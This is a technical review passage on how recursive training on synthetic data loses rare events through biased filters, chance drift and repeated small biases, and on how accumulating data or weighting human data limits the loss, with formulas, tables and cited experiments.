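Even a filter that makes no mistakes can reject more of the rare cases, because models make more errors on them. *CasualSynth* (2026) identifies this problem in a method that first draws the facts of a record and then has a language model write the text. For example, a record might specify a temperature of 39°C, but the model might write that the patient has no fever. Discarding the record would remove unusual combinations of facts most often, so the method keeps the facts, gives the model an explanation of the error, and has it try again. Some rare combinations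 still fail after the last attempt.

In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's open-source tool for building synthetic datasets, which has supplied data for the company's Nemotron models. They similarly warn that rejecting failed records can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases, and they recommend auditing the rejects. The tool keeps the rejected records and the reasons they failed, so developers can compare acceptance rates between common and rare cases. It also lets developers set how often an attribute, such as a type of fault, should appear, while a model writes the text. This works only for events that the developers have thought of and whose frequency is known.

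Similarity filters are also risky because the reference set may lack the rare cases. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied organizations such as hospitals and banks that can't pool their records and so check synthetic data against their own. In their mathematical model, each round generates data from a bell curve, keeps the fraction closest to a fixed target, and adds it to all earlier data. Without selection, the spread of the accumulated data stays close to its original value, but with selection it shrinks towards zero, even though the real data stays in the set. The shrinkage follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then slows.

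They also simulated a mixture of unequal groups and, separately, a heavy-tailed distribution. The table gives results after 200 rounds with 500 samples per round. The results for the smallest group come from the mixture, and the average size of values comes from the heavy-tailed distribution, where it started at about 2.

| Regime | Share of the smallest group | Average size of heavy-tailed values |
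|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 24% | 1.98 |
| Accumulation with selection | 16% | 0.23 |
| Replacement | 21% | 1.62 |
| Replacement with selection | 1% | 0.0006 |

Increasing the sample from 100 to 500 hardly changed the results for accumulation with selection. With a larger sample, fewer cases are lost by chance, but it doesn't correct for a filter that rejects the same cases every time. But the group in this simulation was far from rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would survive.

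Qiao and colleagues ran a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When they used only airplanes as the reference, variety quickly declined. They then divided the real images very unevenly among ten parties. In each round, a selection method chose a quarter of the generated images to add to the pool. After ten rounds, random selection scored 0.48 on recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the generated images cover. Two methods that matched generated images to a single party's skewed collection scored 0.35 and 0.47.

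Pooled references did better. The parties computed stand-ins for their combined data without exchanging images, and selecting against these raised recall to 0.57 and 0.58. The distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, fell from 106 with random selection to 85 and 71. The original images trained the first model but were never added to the pool, so the test was harsher than ordinary accumulation. The harm from a narrow reference also depended on the kind of image. On photographs of faces, which resemble one another more, matching to skewed references still beat random selection.

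The same problem appeared with language. Qiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on news summaries and filtered its output against technology articles alone. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected summaries.

### When verification helps

Other experiments found large benefits from filtering. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, then used its answers to train new models. Without filtering, even a model trained on 10 million synthetic examples was worse than the one that generated them. When a perfect check kept only answers within 1% of the correct values, accuracy nearly doubled.

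Imperfect checks can also work. Suppose a filter keeps a fraction φ of correct answers and ψ of wrong ones. In a simplified classification task with unlimited synthetic data, Feng and colleagues prove that the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the reverse of the right answers if it is above. A filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so it can tolerate a generator that is usually wrong. But the formula assumes the same rates for all inputs. If one applies it separately to a group of rare cases, where the generator errs more and the filter is less reliable, that group could fall on the wrong side of the threshold while overall accuracy improves.

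A better model isn't always a better filter. In a test on news summaries, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was no more useful than random selection for filtering Llama-2's output. Llama-2 was better at filtering its own output, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it tended to select examples that were easy to learn. Such selection can raise the average score, but it is likely to make unusual examples less likely to be kept.

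In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that a model retrained repeatedly on filtered synthetic data can improve at first but ends up at the filter's own estimate of the truth, including any bias in it. They also trained an image model on only 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the most realistic tenth of the images. Its score reached 21.2 (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter severely degraded the model.

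To get this result, Yi and colleagues selected the top tenth separately for each digit, because digits easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. Improvement still leveled off, partly because the filter disproportionately rejected the harder variants of each digit. Quotas like these protect the categories a developer has named, but not the rare cases within them.

These studies don't contradict Qiao and colleagues. The benefits they report are mostly in average accuracy or quality, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) likewise analyzes how verification affects overall prediction risk. A filter can improve such averages by removing many common errors, even if it also removes a few valid rare cases. How much it harms the tail depends on whether it can recognize valid rare cases and whether the developer replaces the ones it rejects.

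### Training models to sample in the right proportions

A developer can also try to correct the probabilities before generation. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) took 12 models from four families, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and trained them to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One version of the training gave the model the correct probability for each possible next token, while the other gave it many numbers drawn from the distribution to learn the proportions from. The researchers trained the models on 24 types of distribution and held back another 12 for testing.

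Both versions reduced the distance between the models' samples and the target distribution, typically by a factor of two to four, including on the types the models had not trained on. Some of the benefit carried over to ordinary language. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a random city, animal or similar item, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to as much as 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 36% to as much as 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models are smaller relatives of the two that generated most of the K2 Team's synthetic text.

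However, more variety doesn't mean that each item appears at the right rate, and the tests drew only 1,000 numbers per prompt, too few to check an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The training targets also covered a limited range of values and assigned the probability of anything more extreme to the ends of that range. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme events matter most.

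The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school mathematics problems and reduced overall ability in most of the models, especially the smaller ones. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, most models spread them more evenly than before the training, but several produced fewer usable questions.

Baldelli and colleagues point out that if a developer already knows the right frequencies, an ordinary random number generator is exact and takes less compute. Their method is more useful when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, which is usually the case with rare events in text. But they trained the models to follow proportions stated in a prompt, not to discover how often an unfamiliar accident happens. They also did not use the recalibrated models to produce training data, so whether a later model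 would learn more accurate probabilities from such data is untested.

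## Chance loss of rare events over repeated rounds

Even with plain sampling and no filter, repeated rounds of training remove rare events by chance. When each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, a later model can't recover events that a sample missed. We can isolate this effect by assuming that the learner is unbiased, meaning that the probabilities it learns match those of its source on average, so any loss is due to chance.

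### The recursion

Suppose each round's dataset contains n maintenance reports, and X_k of the reports in round k mention a certain fault. The simplest unbiased learner copies the frequencies in its data, so the next model mentions the fault with probability X_k/n. The number of mentions in its own n reports is a draw from a binomial distribution:

X_(k+1) ~ Binomial(n, X_k / n)

If three reports mention the fault, the next dataset will contain three mentions on average, but it could easily contain one or five. The next model learns the rate in that dataset, so later counts don't tend to return to three. The next dataset also has a 5% chance of containing no mention at all. If that happens, a model that gives the fault zero probability never writes about it, so every later count is zero unless outside data reintroduces the fault.

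Population geneticists have used the same recursion, which they call the Wright–Fisher model, since the early 1930s. It describes a population of fixed size in which every generation replaces the last and each new gene is a copy of one drawn at random from the parents. Even a variant that gives no advantage or disadvantage becomes more or less common by chance, which is called genetic drift. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, extended this theory to chains of learners, each of which estimates a model from the previous learner's output. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the comparison with genetic drift for language models. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that the comparison is exact in one case, when each round replaces the whole corpus and the model is a unigram model, which learns only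 how often each word occurs.

### How long a rare event survives

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated the chance that an event survives a given number of rounds. The algebra is simplest if each count comes from a Poisson distribution instead of a binomial one, which makes little difference for rare events. An event that appears λ times in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability

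Pr(X_k > 0) = 1 − exp(−λ × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

The formula can be derived one round at a time. A Poisson count with mean λ is zero with probability e^(−λ), so g_1 is 1. For two rounds, averaging e^(−X_1) over the possible values of the first count, X_1, gives exp(−λ(1 − e^(−1))), so g_2 is about 0.632. Each further round repeats this step, and g falls to about 0.172 by the tenth round.

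| Occurrences in the original data (λ) | Present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Average count after 10 rounds, if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 40% | 6% | 7.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 12.2 |

The number of rounds an event is likely to survive is roughly proportional to its initial count. Suresh and colleagues prove that g_k lies between 1/k and 3/k, and it approaches 2/k as k grows, so survival depends mainly on the ratio of λ to k. An event with ten original occurrences is about as likely to survive 100 rounds as an event with one is to survive ten. The chance of survival drops to one half after about 27 rounds for an event with ten original occurrences and about 290 rounds for an event with 100.

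*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same formula, with 2/k in place of g_k, by treating the rounds as continuous time. For a single occurrence and ten rounds, it gives a survival chance of 18% instead of 16%, and the difference shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The researchers also compared their theory with a small neural network. It learned to predict sequences that moved among 30 states, then trained repeatedly on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. They repeated the process 100 times and recorded when the first state disappeared. This took 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched the theory. A neural network can therefore behave like the simple counting learner. But with only 30 states and so much data, this network had little need to generalize from one state to another,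 which a language model must do.

### Why averages hide the error

Consider many independent lines of models, where each model in a line trains on the previous one's output. The expected count of a rare event stays the same from round to round, so if the event starts with one occurrence, the average count across lines is still one after ten rounds. By then, 84% of the lines have lost the event, so the remaining 16% overstate its frequency about sixfold on average.

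A simulation by Carr (2025), in *Genetic Drift of rare neutral alleles in multiple populations*, shows the same effect in genes. Each of 100 populations started with 20 copies of a gene, one of which was a new variant, so the variant started at 5%. Most populations lost it within 50 generations, but in five it eventually replaced every other version. The average frequency across all 100 populations was therefore still 5%, although each population ended at either 0% or 100%. Theory predicts five such replacements on average, so getting exactly five was partly luck.

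In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the general result for a language model that learns by counting. In any context, each line eventually produces only one token, and the chance that it is a particular token equals that token's original probability. A fault with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would eventually become certain in one line out of 1,000 and impossible in the others, though on average this takes at least on the order of n rounds.

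The constant average can mislead an evaluator. Suppose 1,000 lines each start with 1,000 reports, one of which mentions the fault, and that 1 in 1,000 is also the true rate. After ten rounds, about 842 lines give the fault zero probability and 158 give it an average of 6.3 in 1,000. The average forecast across all lines is still 1 in 1,000, which matches the observed frequency. Grouping the forecasts by stated probability would reveal the error only if the groups were fine enough to separate 0% from 0.63%. Most calibration tables would put both in the same group, where the errors cancel.

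Averaging can also hide the damage within a single line. Of the 10,000 mishaps that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 1,600 remain after ten rounds if each round draws 100,000 cases and the sample of real cases counts as the first round. The other 8,400 have a combined true probability of 8.4%, so about one real case in 12 would involve a mishap to which the model gives no probability. An evaluator who checked only the model's total probability for all 10,000 mishaps would miss this, because the total stays close to 10%, as it did after one round. The remaining mishaps are now about six times too common, which makes up for the missing ones.

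Two other common measures also miss this loss. The Good–Turing estimate, applied to the tenth round's data, would put the missing probability at about 0.2%. That is correct for the part of the ninth model's output that the tenth sample omits, but the estimate can't detect events that disappeared in earlier rounds. The second measure, the chance that two random draws differ, would hardly change. Seddik and colleagues show that its expected value falls by a fraction 1/n per round, where n is the number of cases per round. With 100,000 cases per round, it would fall by only 0.01% over ten rounds, while 84% of the mishaps disappeared.

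Events that survive can also have badly wrong probabilities. In the Poisson version, each round adds λ to the variance of the count, so after k rounds the typical error, relative to the true count, is √(k/λ). After ten rounds, this error is about 320% for an event that started with one occurrence, 100% for ten occurrences and 10% for 1,000. An event that started with ten occurrences will usually still be present, but its estimated rate may be half or twice the true rate.

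Averaging the forecasts of many independent lines would reduce this error. With 100 lines, the typical error for the rarest of these events would fall from 320% to 32%. But current models are far from independent, because several developers train on the same public collections of synthetic text. An event missing from a shared collection may be missing from all of their models.

### Extreme values

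Many rare events, such as floods, are extreme values of a measurement. Suresh and colleagues studied a learner that fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to n measurements, generates n new ones from it and repeats the process on those. Each round multiplies the estimated variance by a random factor that is 1 on average. The variance still tends to shrink over many rounds, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value.

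The spread therefore goes to zero in practically every line, although the average variance over all lines stays the same. If σ_0 is the initial standard deviation, the chance that it is still above some value ε after k rounds is at most

(σ_0 / ε) × exp(−k / (4n − 1))

The number of rounds over which variance is lost is proportional to n, the number of measurements per round. With n = 100, the median line has lost nearly two thirds of its variance after 100 rounds.

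*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) extends this pattern to exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, and for these distributions it makes certain averages under the model equal to those in the data. The expected values of these averages stay the same from round to round, but in each line of retraining the averages themselves drift until the model can produce only a narrow range of outcomes.

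Forecasts of extreme values go wrong long before the spread collapses. With 1,000 measurements per round, the standard deviation is typically off by about 7% after ten rounds. The true chance of exceeding a level three standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740. A model whose standard deviation is 7% too small would put it at 1 in 1,600, and one whose standard deviation is 7% too large would put it at 1 in 400. The average estimate over many lines is somewhat too high here, because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. The average is guaranteed to stay constant for the mean and variance that the learner estimates, but not for every probability calculated from them.

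Larger samples slow the drift, and samples that grow fast enough can keep the variance from reaching zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance in this type of process goes to zero only if the sum of 1/n over all rounds grows without limit, where n is the sample size in each round. Doubling the sample each round prevents that loss, but adding the same number of measurements each round doesn't. Rare events lost in the early, smaller samples would still be missing.

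### Smoothing and generalization

The survival formula assumes a unigram model, independent draws and a learner that estimates frequencies about as well as the data allow. Suresh and colleagues also tested it on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens per round. The number of distinct words that survived still closely matched their theory.

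However, an event can disappear while all the words for it remain. Riis trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran the process for ten rounds. Rare combinations of words disappeared, so the model had to rely on shorter contexts and its text became more generic. For a rare accident, λ is therefore the number of independent accounts of it, which may be much smaller than the number of times its words occur. Ten mentions in one document count for less than one mention in each of ten documents, because mentions in the same document are not independent.

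Most language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so an event that disappears from one round of synthetic data can usually, in principle, reappear in a later one. Statisticians get a similar effect by smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes a linguistic model that does this through a prior, a set of assumptions that a learner holds before seeing any data. The prior acts like mutation in genetics and allows lost variants to return.

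Rare events that disappear may not return at the right rate. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of learners who update a prior by Bayes' rule converges to that prior, so the original data eventually no longer affects the result. For example, if each learner sorts 1,000 reports into 100 categories and adds 0.1 to each count, the rate of a fault that truly occurs once in 1,000 reports would rise on average to about 1 in 540 after ten rounds and eventually approach 1 in 100. Some priors do not prevent extinction. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the rate in a Poisson model still goes to zero under a prior that favors low rates.

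Generalization between related events can help more. Suppose the fault occurs when two independent conditions appear together. If each condition appears in about 32 of 1,000 reports, both appear in about one. A learner that counts combinations has a 16% chance of still producing the fault after ten rounds. A learner that estimates the two conditions separately and multiplies their probabilities has a 99% chance, because each condition has many more examples than the combination. The second learner's typical error is still about 85%, compared with 320% for the first.

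This works only if the conditions are independent. If they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, the second learner will underestimate the fault by a factor of five on average, and averaging over more lines will not correct it. Generalization therefore reduces chance loss but can introduce a bias. Which effect is larger depends on what the learner treats as related, which can't be determined by counting the training examples.

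In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) separated the sampling of examples from the learner's response to them. They calculated the sampling step exactly and measured the learner's response by training many models for a single round. They aimed to forecast how often the most typical examples of a rare group would fall below half their true share after six rounds. Each round used only 128 training examples, a mixture of fresh real data and synthetic data, some of it with added noise.

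In 2,178 simulated settings, the researchers' forecasts based on exact counts differed from the simulated risk by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for a bell-curve approximation. Counts alone were not enough for accurate forecasts with a neural network that generated images of clothing. When the researchers varied the added noise, forecasts that assumed the network would copy the proportions in its training data were off by 10.8 points on average. Using the network's measured response reduced the error to 3.1 points.

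## Biases that point the same way, and the effect of human data

Chance errors average out across many lines of models, but a bias that repeats in the same direction shifts every line that way. Truncation, low temperatures and filters can all cause such a bias, as can a learner that gives rare cases too little probability.

### A small error repeated every round

As an illustration, suppose that every model underweights a rare event by a fraction ε relative to its training mix. A share α of each mix is fresh human data, and the previous model generates the rest. Let r_t be the event's frequency in the output of the t-th model, divided by its true frequency. Then

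r_(t+1) = (1 − ε) × (α + (1 − α) × r_t), starting from r_0 = 1

With ε = 5% and no human data, the event falls to 95% of its true frequency after one round and 60% after ten. With human data, the decline stops at

r = (1 − ε)α / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − α))

| Human share of each mix | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
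| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When the human share α and the bias ε are both small, the event settles at about α/(α + ε) of its true frequency, so the result depends on the ratio of α to ε. If both are 5%, for example, the event settles at about half its true frequency. The table also shows that a short experiment can understate the benefit of human data. After ten rounds, a human share of 1% looks hardly better than none, even though it keeps the event from disappearing in the long run.

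The bias can also be upward. If every model overweights the event by 5% and 10% of the training data is human, the event's frequency can rise to 1.9 times its true value. With less than about 4.8% human data, the frequency would keep growing until the event was no longer rare.

More data reduces chance errors but does not change a fixed bias ε. An event with 100 occurrences per round has a typical chance error of about 32% after ten rounds of replacement, slightly less than the 40% lost to the bias. With 10,000 occurrences per round, the chance error falls to about 3%, but the bias still removes 40%.

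*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters. In one example, each round estimates the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 from n measurements, then generates the next n from that estimate. With an unbiased estimator, the estimate moves by about 1/√n in a random direction each round. With 10,000 measurements per round, the typical error after 100 rounds is 0.1. If the estimator also adds 1/√n every round, these additions total 1.

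A shift of this size greatly changes the estimated probabilities of extreme values. The shifted model would give a measurement at least three standard deviations above the true mean a probability of one in 44, instead of one in 740. It would give a measurement at least that far below the true mean a probability of about one in 32,000.

Increasing the synthetic sample size each round can keep the error under control, but the sample must grow much faster if the estimator is biased. Xu and colleagues show that it must grow slightly faster than the round number for an unbiased estimator, and faster than the square of the round number in the biased example. By the hundredth round, that means roughly 100 times the original sample for the unbiased estimator and 10,000 times for the biased one. Growth helps the biased estimator only because its bias shrinks as the sample grows, whereas a filter's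 bias does not.

### Sampling a label or choosing the likeliest

A model can introduce such a bias even if it has learned the right probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, that don't show which job each woman has. A model that always chooses the most likely label calls all of them nurses and is right 67% of the time. If it instead draws labels from the learned probabilities, it calls a random two thirds of them nurses and is right only 56% of the time, but it preserves the proportions in the next model's training data.

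The same choice is more damaging for rare events. If one in 1,000 patients with a common complaint has a dangerous cause, a model that always chooses the likeliest diagnosis never gives the dangerous one. In the illustration, ε is then 100%, and the event disappears from the model's output whatever the human share. A later model still learns a probability above zero, because the human data contains the event. With a human share of one half, that probability settles at half the true frequency.

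In Taori and Hashimoto's setup, the first model trains on human-labeled examples. Each later round adds m new human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the latest model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The images or prompts always come from the same source, so the feedback affects only the labels. The researchers track a statistic, such as the share of images labeled "nurse", and compare its value in the model's labels with its value in human labels.

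They call a training method consistently calibrated if, on average, this statistic differs by at most δ between the model's labels and its training data. The condition must hold for every possible way of labeling the same inputs, because the labels change from round to round. It concerns how often the model produces a label and doesn't require the model's confidence in any single answer to be right.

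If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total error after any number of rounds is at most

(m + k)/m × δ

Each model adds an error of at most δ to whatever error its training data already contains. Only the model-labeled share of new data, q = k/(m + k), passes on the old error. The total error is therefore at most δ × (1 + q + q² + …) = δ × (m + k)/m. This bound is 2δ if half of the new labels are human and 5δ if one in five is.

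### Three experiments with feedback

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the bound on image classification. They used a large set of CIFAR-style pictures, half of them of dogs and the rest split among nine other classes. They started with 50,000 pictures, added 5,000 per round, and retrained the classifier from scratch each time. After about 90 rounds, the share of pictures labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half. Both increases were well within the bound. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

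The classifier remained stable even though it always chose its likeliest label. To explain this, the researchers draw on earlier evidence that networks trained until they fit their data almost perfectly tend to reproduce the label proportions within any group of inputs they can recognize. Such a network behaves much like one that samples its labels. This may not protect a rare case if the network can't distinguish it from common ones.

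The second experiment was much less stable. The models had to identify the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto examined activities where 60–80% of the human labels were female, with an average of about 70%. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" in 90% of these cases. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labeled 80% of new images and 95% when it labeled half. The bound quickly exceeded 100%, so it no longer constrained the result. For activities with a male majority, the female share fell from 20–40% in the human data to below 10% in the predictions.

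The first model did most of the damage, reducing the minority label from 30% to 10% before any feedback. The feedback then reduced it to 3% or 5%. If every later model had also kept a third of the minority share in its training data, the final figures would have been about 5% and 7%. The proportional loss therefore seems to have increased as the label became rarer. If this is also true of rarer events, the illustration underestimates the loss by keeping ε constant.

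In the third experiment, GPT-2-small completed sentences from a dataset in which 23% of the human continuations were toxic. The model wrote 80% of the new continuations, using either top-p sampling at 0.9 or beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. With both methods, about 14.5% of the first model's continuations were toxic. After 13 rounds, that share was unchanged with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. The two methods differed more in their use of quotation marks, which often appeared in repetitive text. The average number per continuation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

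The increase under beam search exceeded the calculated bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, but δ is defined as the largest error over all possible labelings, so their estimate could be too low. A developer who measures only the first model could also underestimate δ.

Overfitting the model by training it for five times as long also stabilized beam search, but this method is impractical. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599, and the share of five-token sequences in the output that were copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. A model can therefore reproduce the right proportion of one feature while becoming much worse at predicting text.

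### The bound applied to a rare event

None of these experiments involved an event as rare as 1 in 1,000, and for such events the bound can be nearly useless. Suppose there is one human example for every nine synthetic ones and δ is 0.0005. The bound then allows an error of 0.005. If an event has a frequency of 30%, the model's estimate must lie between 29.5% and 30.5%. But for a 1-in-1,000 event, the estimate could fall to zero or rise to six times the true frequency without exceeding the bound.

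A model can also meet a δ of 0.0005 while badly underestimating a rare event. Halving the frequency of a 1-in-1,000 event is an error of only 0.0005. If every model does this and a tenth of each mix is human data, the event's frequency settles at 9% of its true value. The total error is then about 0.0009, less than a fifth of the bound.

The bound would be useful if δ were small compared with the event's frequency. With the same mix, keeping a 1-in-1,000 event within 10% of its true frequency requires a δ of at most 0.00001. An evaluator would need about 10 million outputs just to reduce the sampling error of the measured frequency to that level, so the bound can be impractical to apply to the tail even when it is mathematically correct.

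### What accumulation guarantees

Many of the more reassuring results on repeated training assume that developers keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes linear regression in which each round's model labels a new dataset of the same size. The squared test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new dataset replaces the old data, but never exceeds a fixed limit if the new data is added to the old.

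The limit exists because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The batch added in round i is 1/i of the total, so its chance error shifts the estimate by only 1/i as much as the first batch's did and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. The squared error therefore stays below 1.64 times that of a model trained on the original real data, compared with ten times after ten rounds of replacement. If the training set grows at the same pace but contains only the latest model's output, the error grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

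Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from round to round under replacement, but under accumulation it stayed the same or fell. A model of molecular shapes was also stable over eight rounds of accumulation. The exception was a variational autoencoder, an older type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. Its test error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but less common features such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, even though the original photographs were still in the training set.

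The regression result concerns chance errors, because the estimator is unbiased, but a repeated bias compounds. Suppose each round adds as much synthetic data as there was human data at the start, no new human data arrives, and every model underweights the event by 5% relative to the accumulated data. The tenth model then produces the event at 86% of its true frequency, the hundredth at 77% and the thousandth at 69%. This decline is much slower than under replacement, but it never stops. After t rounds, the event's frequency is roughly proportional to t^(−ε), similar to the power-law shrinkage Qiao and colleagues found when they combined accumulation with a biased filter.

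Accumulation slows the decline because it keeps the data from early models, which were still fairly accurate. After 100 rounds, the original human data makes up only 1% of the total. In the earlier illustration, a constant human share of 1% left the event at 16% of its true frequency, because all the synthetic data came from the latest and most distorted model.

### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the positive result from regression to maximum likelihood fitting in general. Each round adds n samples from the latest model, and the next model fits everything collected so far. Under their assumptions, the distance between the estimated and true parameters is, with high probability, at most

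C × √(log(4d/δ) / n)

Here d is the number of parameters, δ is now the accepted probability of failure, and C is a constant. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, as long as n grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of that number. The models can therefore stay close to the truth even as the human share approaches zero.

The theorem's main assumption is that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the log-probabilities. The model must also be able to represent the true distribution, and the samples must carry enough information about every parameter. This last condition is hard to meet for rare events, because most samples contain almost no information about the rate of a 1-in-1,000 event. The constant C in the theorem accounts for this and can become very large. The theorem also assumes that each model generates data from its full distribution,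 so it doesn't cover truncation or filtering.

Barzilai and Shamir prove that some such assumptions are necessary by constructing cases where accumulation fails quickly. In the first case, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can shorten part of this range, but only if it also gives a little probability to values between 2 and 3, which never occur. The largest of n real values is always slightly below 1, so the first model shortens the range by a tiny amount. With high probability, the distance between its distribution and the true one is at most log(n)/n, so it is an excellent model by ordinary standards.

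When this model generates n values, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one lies between 2 and 3. Models in this family can also place a narrow spike in that region, and the spike gets much narrower and taller as the region's total probability increases. The second model can therefore fit the false value extremely well by putting a spike on it, but this gives the whole region far too much probability. As a result of a negligible error in the first model, the second often generates values that should be impossible, even though its training set still contains all the real data.

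This family of models has to be designed for a particular sample size n. A second construction gives a single family that fails for every n, but only after a number of rounds that increases with n. That number can grow arbitrarily slowly, for example in proportion to log log n, which is only about 3.3 for a trillion samples.

The two constructions show that a good first model and a complete archive of real data do not guarantee a good second model. Barzilai and Shamir describe both as artificial. They believe that neural networks approximately satisfy most of their assumptions, and that rapid failure is unlikely without very abrupt changes in the distribution. The constructions therefore aren't evidence that language models will fail in this way.

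### A continuing supply of human data

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied accumulation with new human data in every round. If a share α of each round's new data is real, and a learner trained on n real examples has an error of at most about n^(−p), then the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as

t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α

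A small human share therefore makes the guaranteed improvement very slow. If the learner isn't the limiting factor, halving the error bound requires multiplying the number of rounds by 4 with a human share of 50%, and by 1,024 with a share of 10%.

The result holds only if the learner's own error disappears as it gets more data, so it does not apply to the constant ε in the illustration. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the real data has a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. For example, if engineers report only half of all faults, a model trained on their reports will not learn the true rate, however many reports it gets. If developers gradually correct the sampling, the models can converge to the truth, but no faster than the correction.

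In a language test, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on about a million tokens of Wikipedia text per round. The model's output lost almost all variety within 50 rounds with no real text, but with 10% real text it stayed varied and perplexity on unseen text kept improving. This is encouraging for overall quality, but the test didn't measure the frequency of any rare event.

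Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, give a condition in which the ratio of human to synthetic data, multiplied by the rarest outcome's frequency in the human data, must exceed the largest training error for any outcome. With one human example for every nine synthetic ones, the error must stay below about 0.00011 if the rarest outcome has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and below about 0.00000011 if its frequency is 1 in a million.

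Meeting this condition keeps the outcome's probability above zero in the long run, but with the same mix, the guaranteed minimum is at most a tenth of the true frequency, even with no training error. Marchi and colleagues also prove that the models converge to a region near a stable distribution, but this proof requires much more human data. If the rarest outcome has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and the temperature is 1, their formula requires over two million human examples for each synthetic one. That much human data is sufficient but far from necessary, since in their equations any positive share eventually restores the correct frequencies under plain sampling with no training error.

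### Giving human data more weight

A developer who can't get more human data can make each example count for more in training. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out the best weight when each round combines new real data with the latest model's output and discards everything older. If ρ is the ratio of real to synthetic examples, the real data should receive a total weight of

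w* = (√(ρ² + 4ρ) − ρ) / 2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When only 10% of the examples are real, the best weight is 0.28. Simply mixing the data is never optimal in this setting. With 10% real data, it nearly doubles the long-run squared error compared with the best weight, though it still does better than training on the new real data alone. These results hold exactly for estimating the mean of a bell curve, and in large samples for a broad class of regression models.

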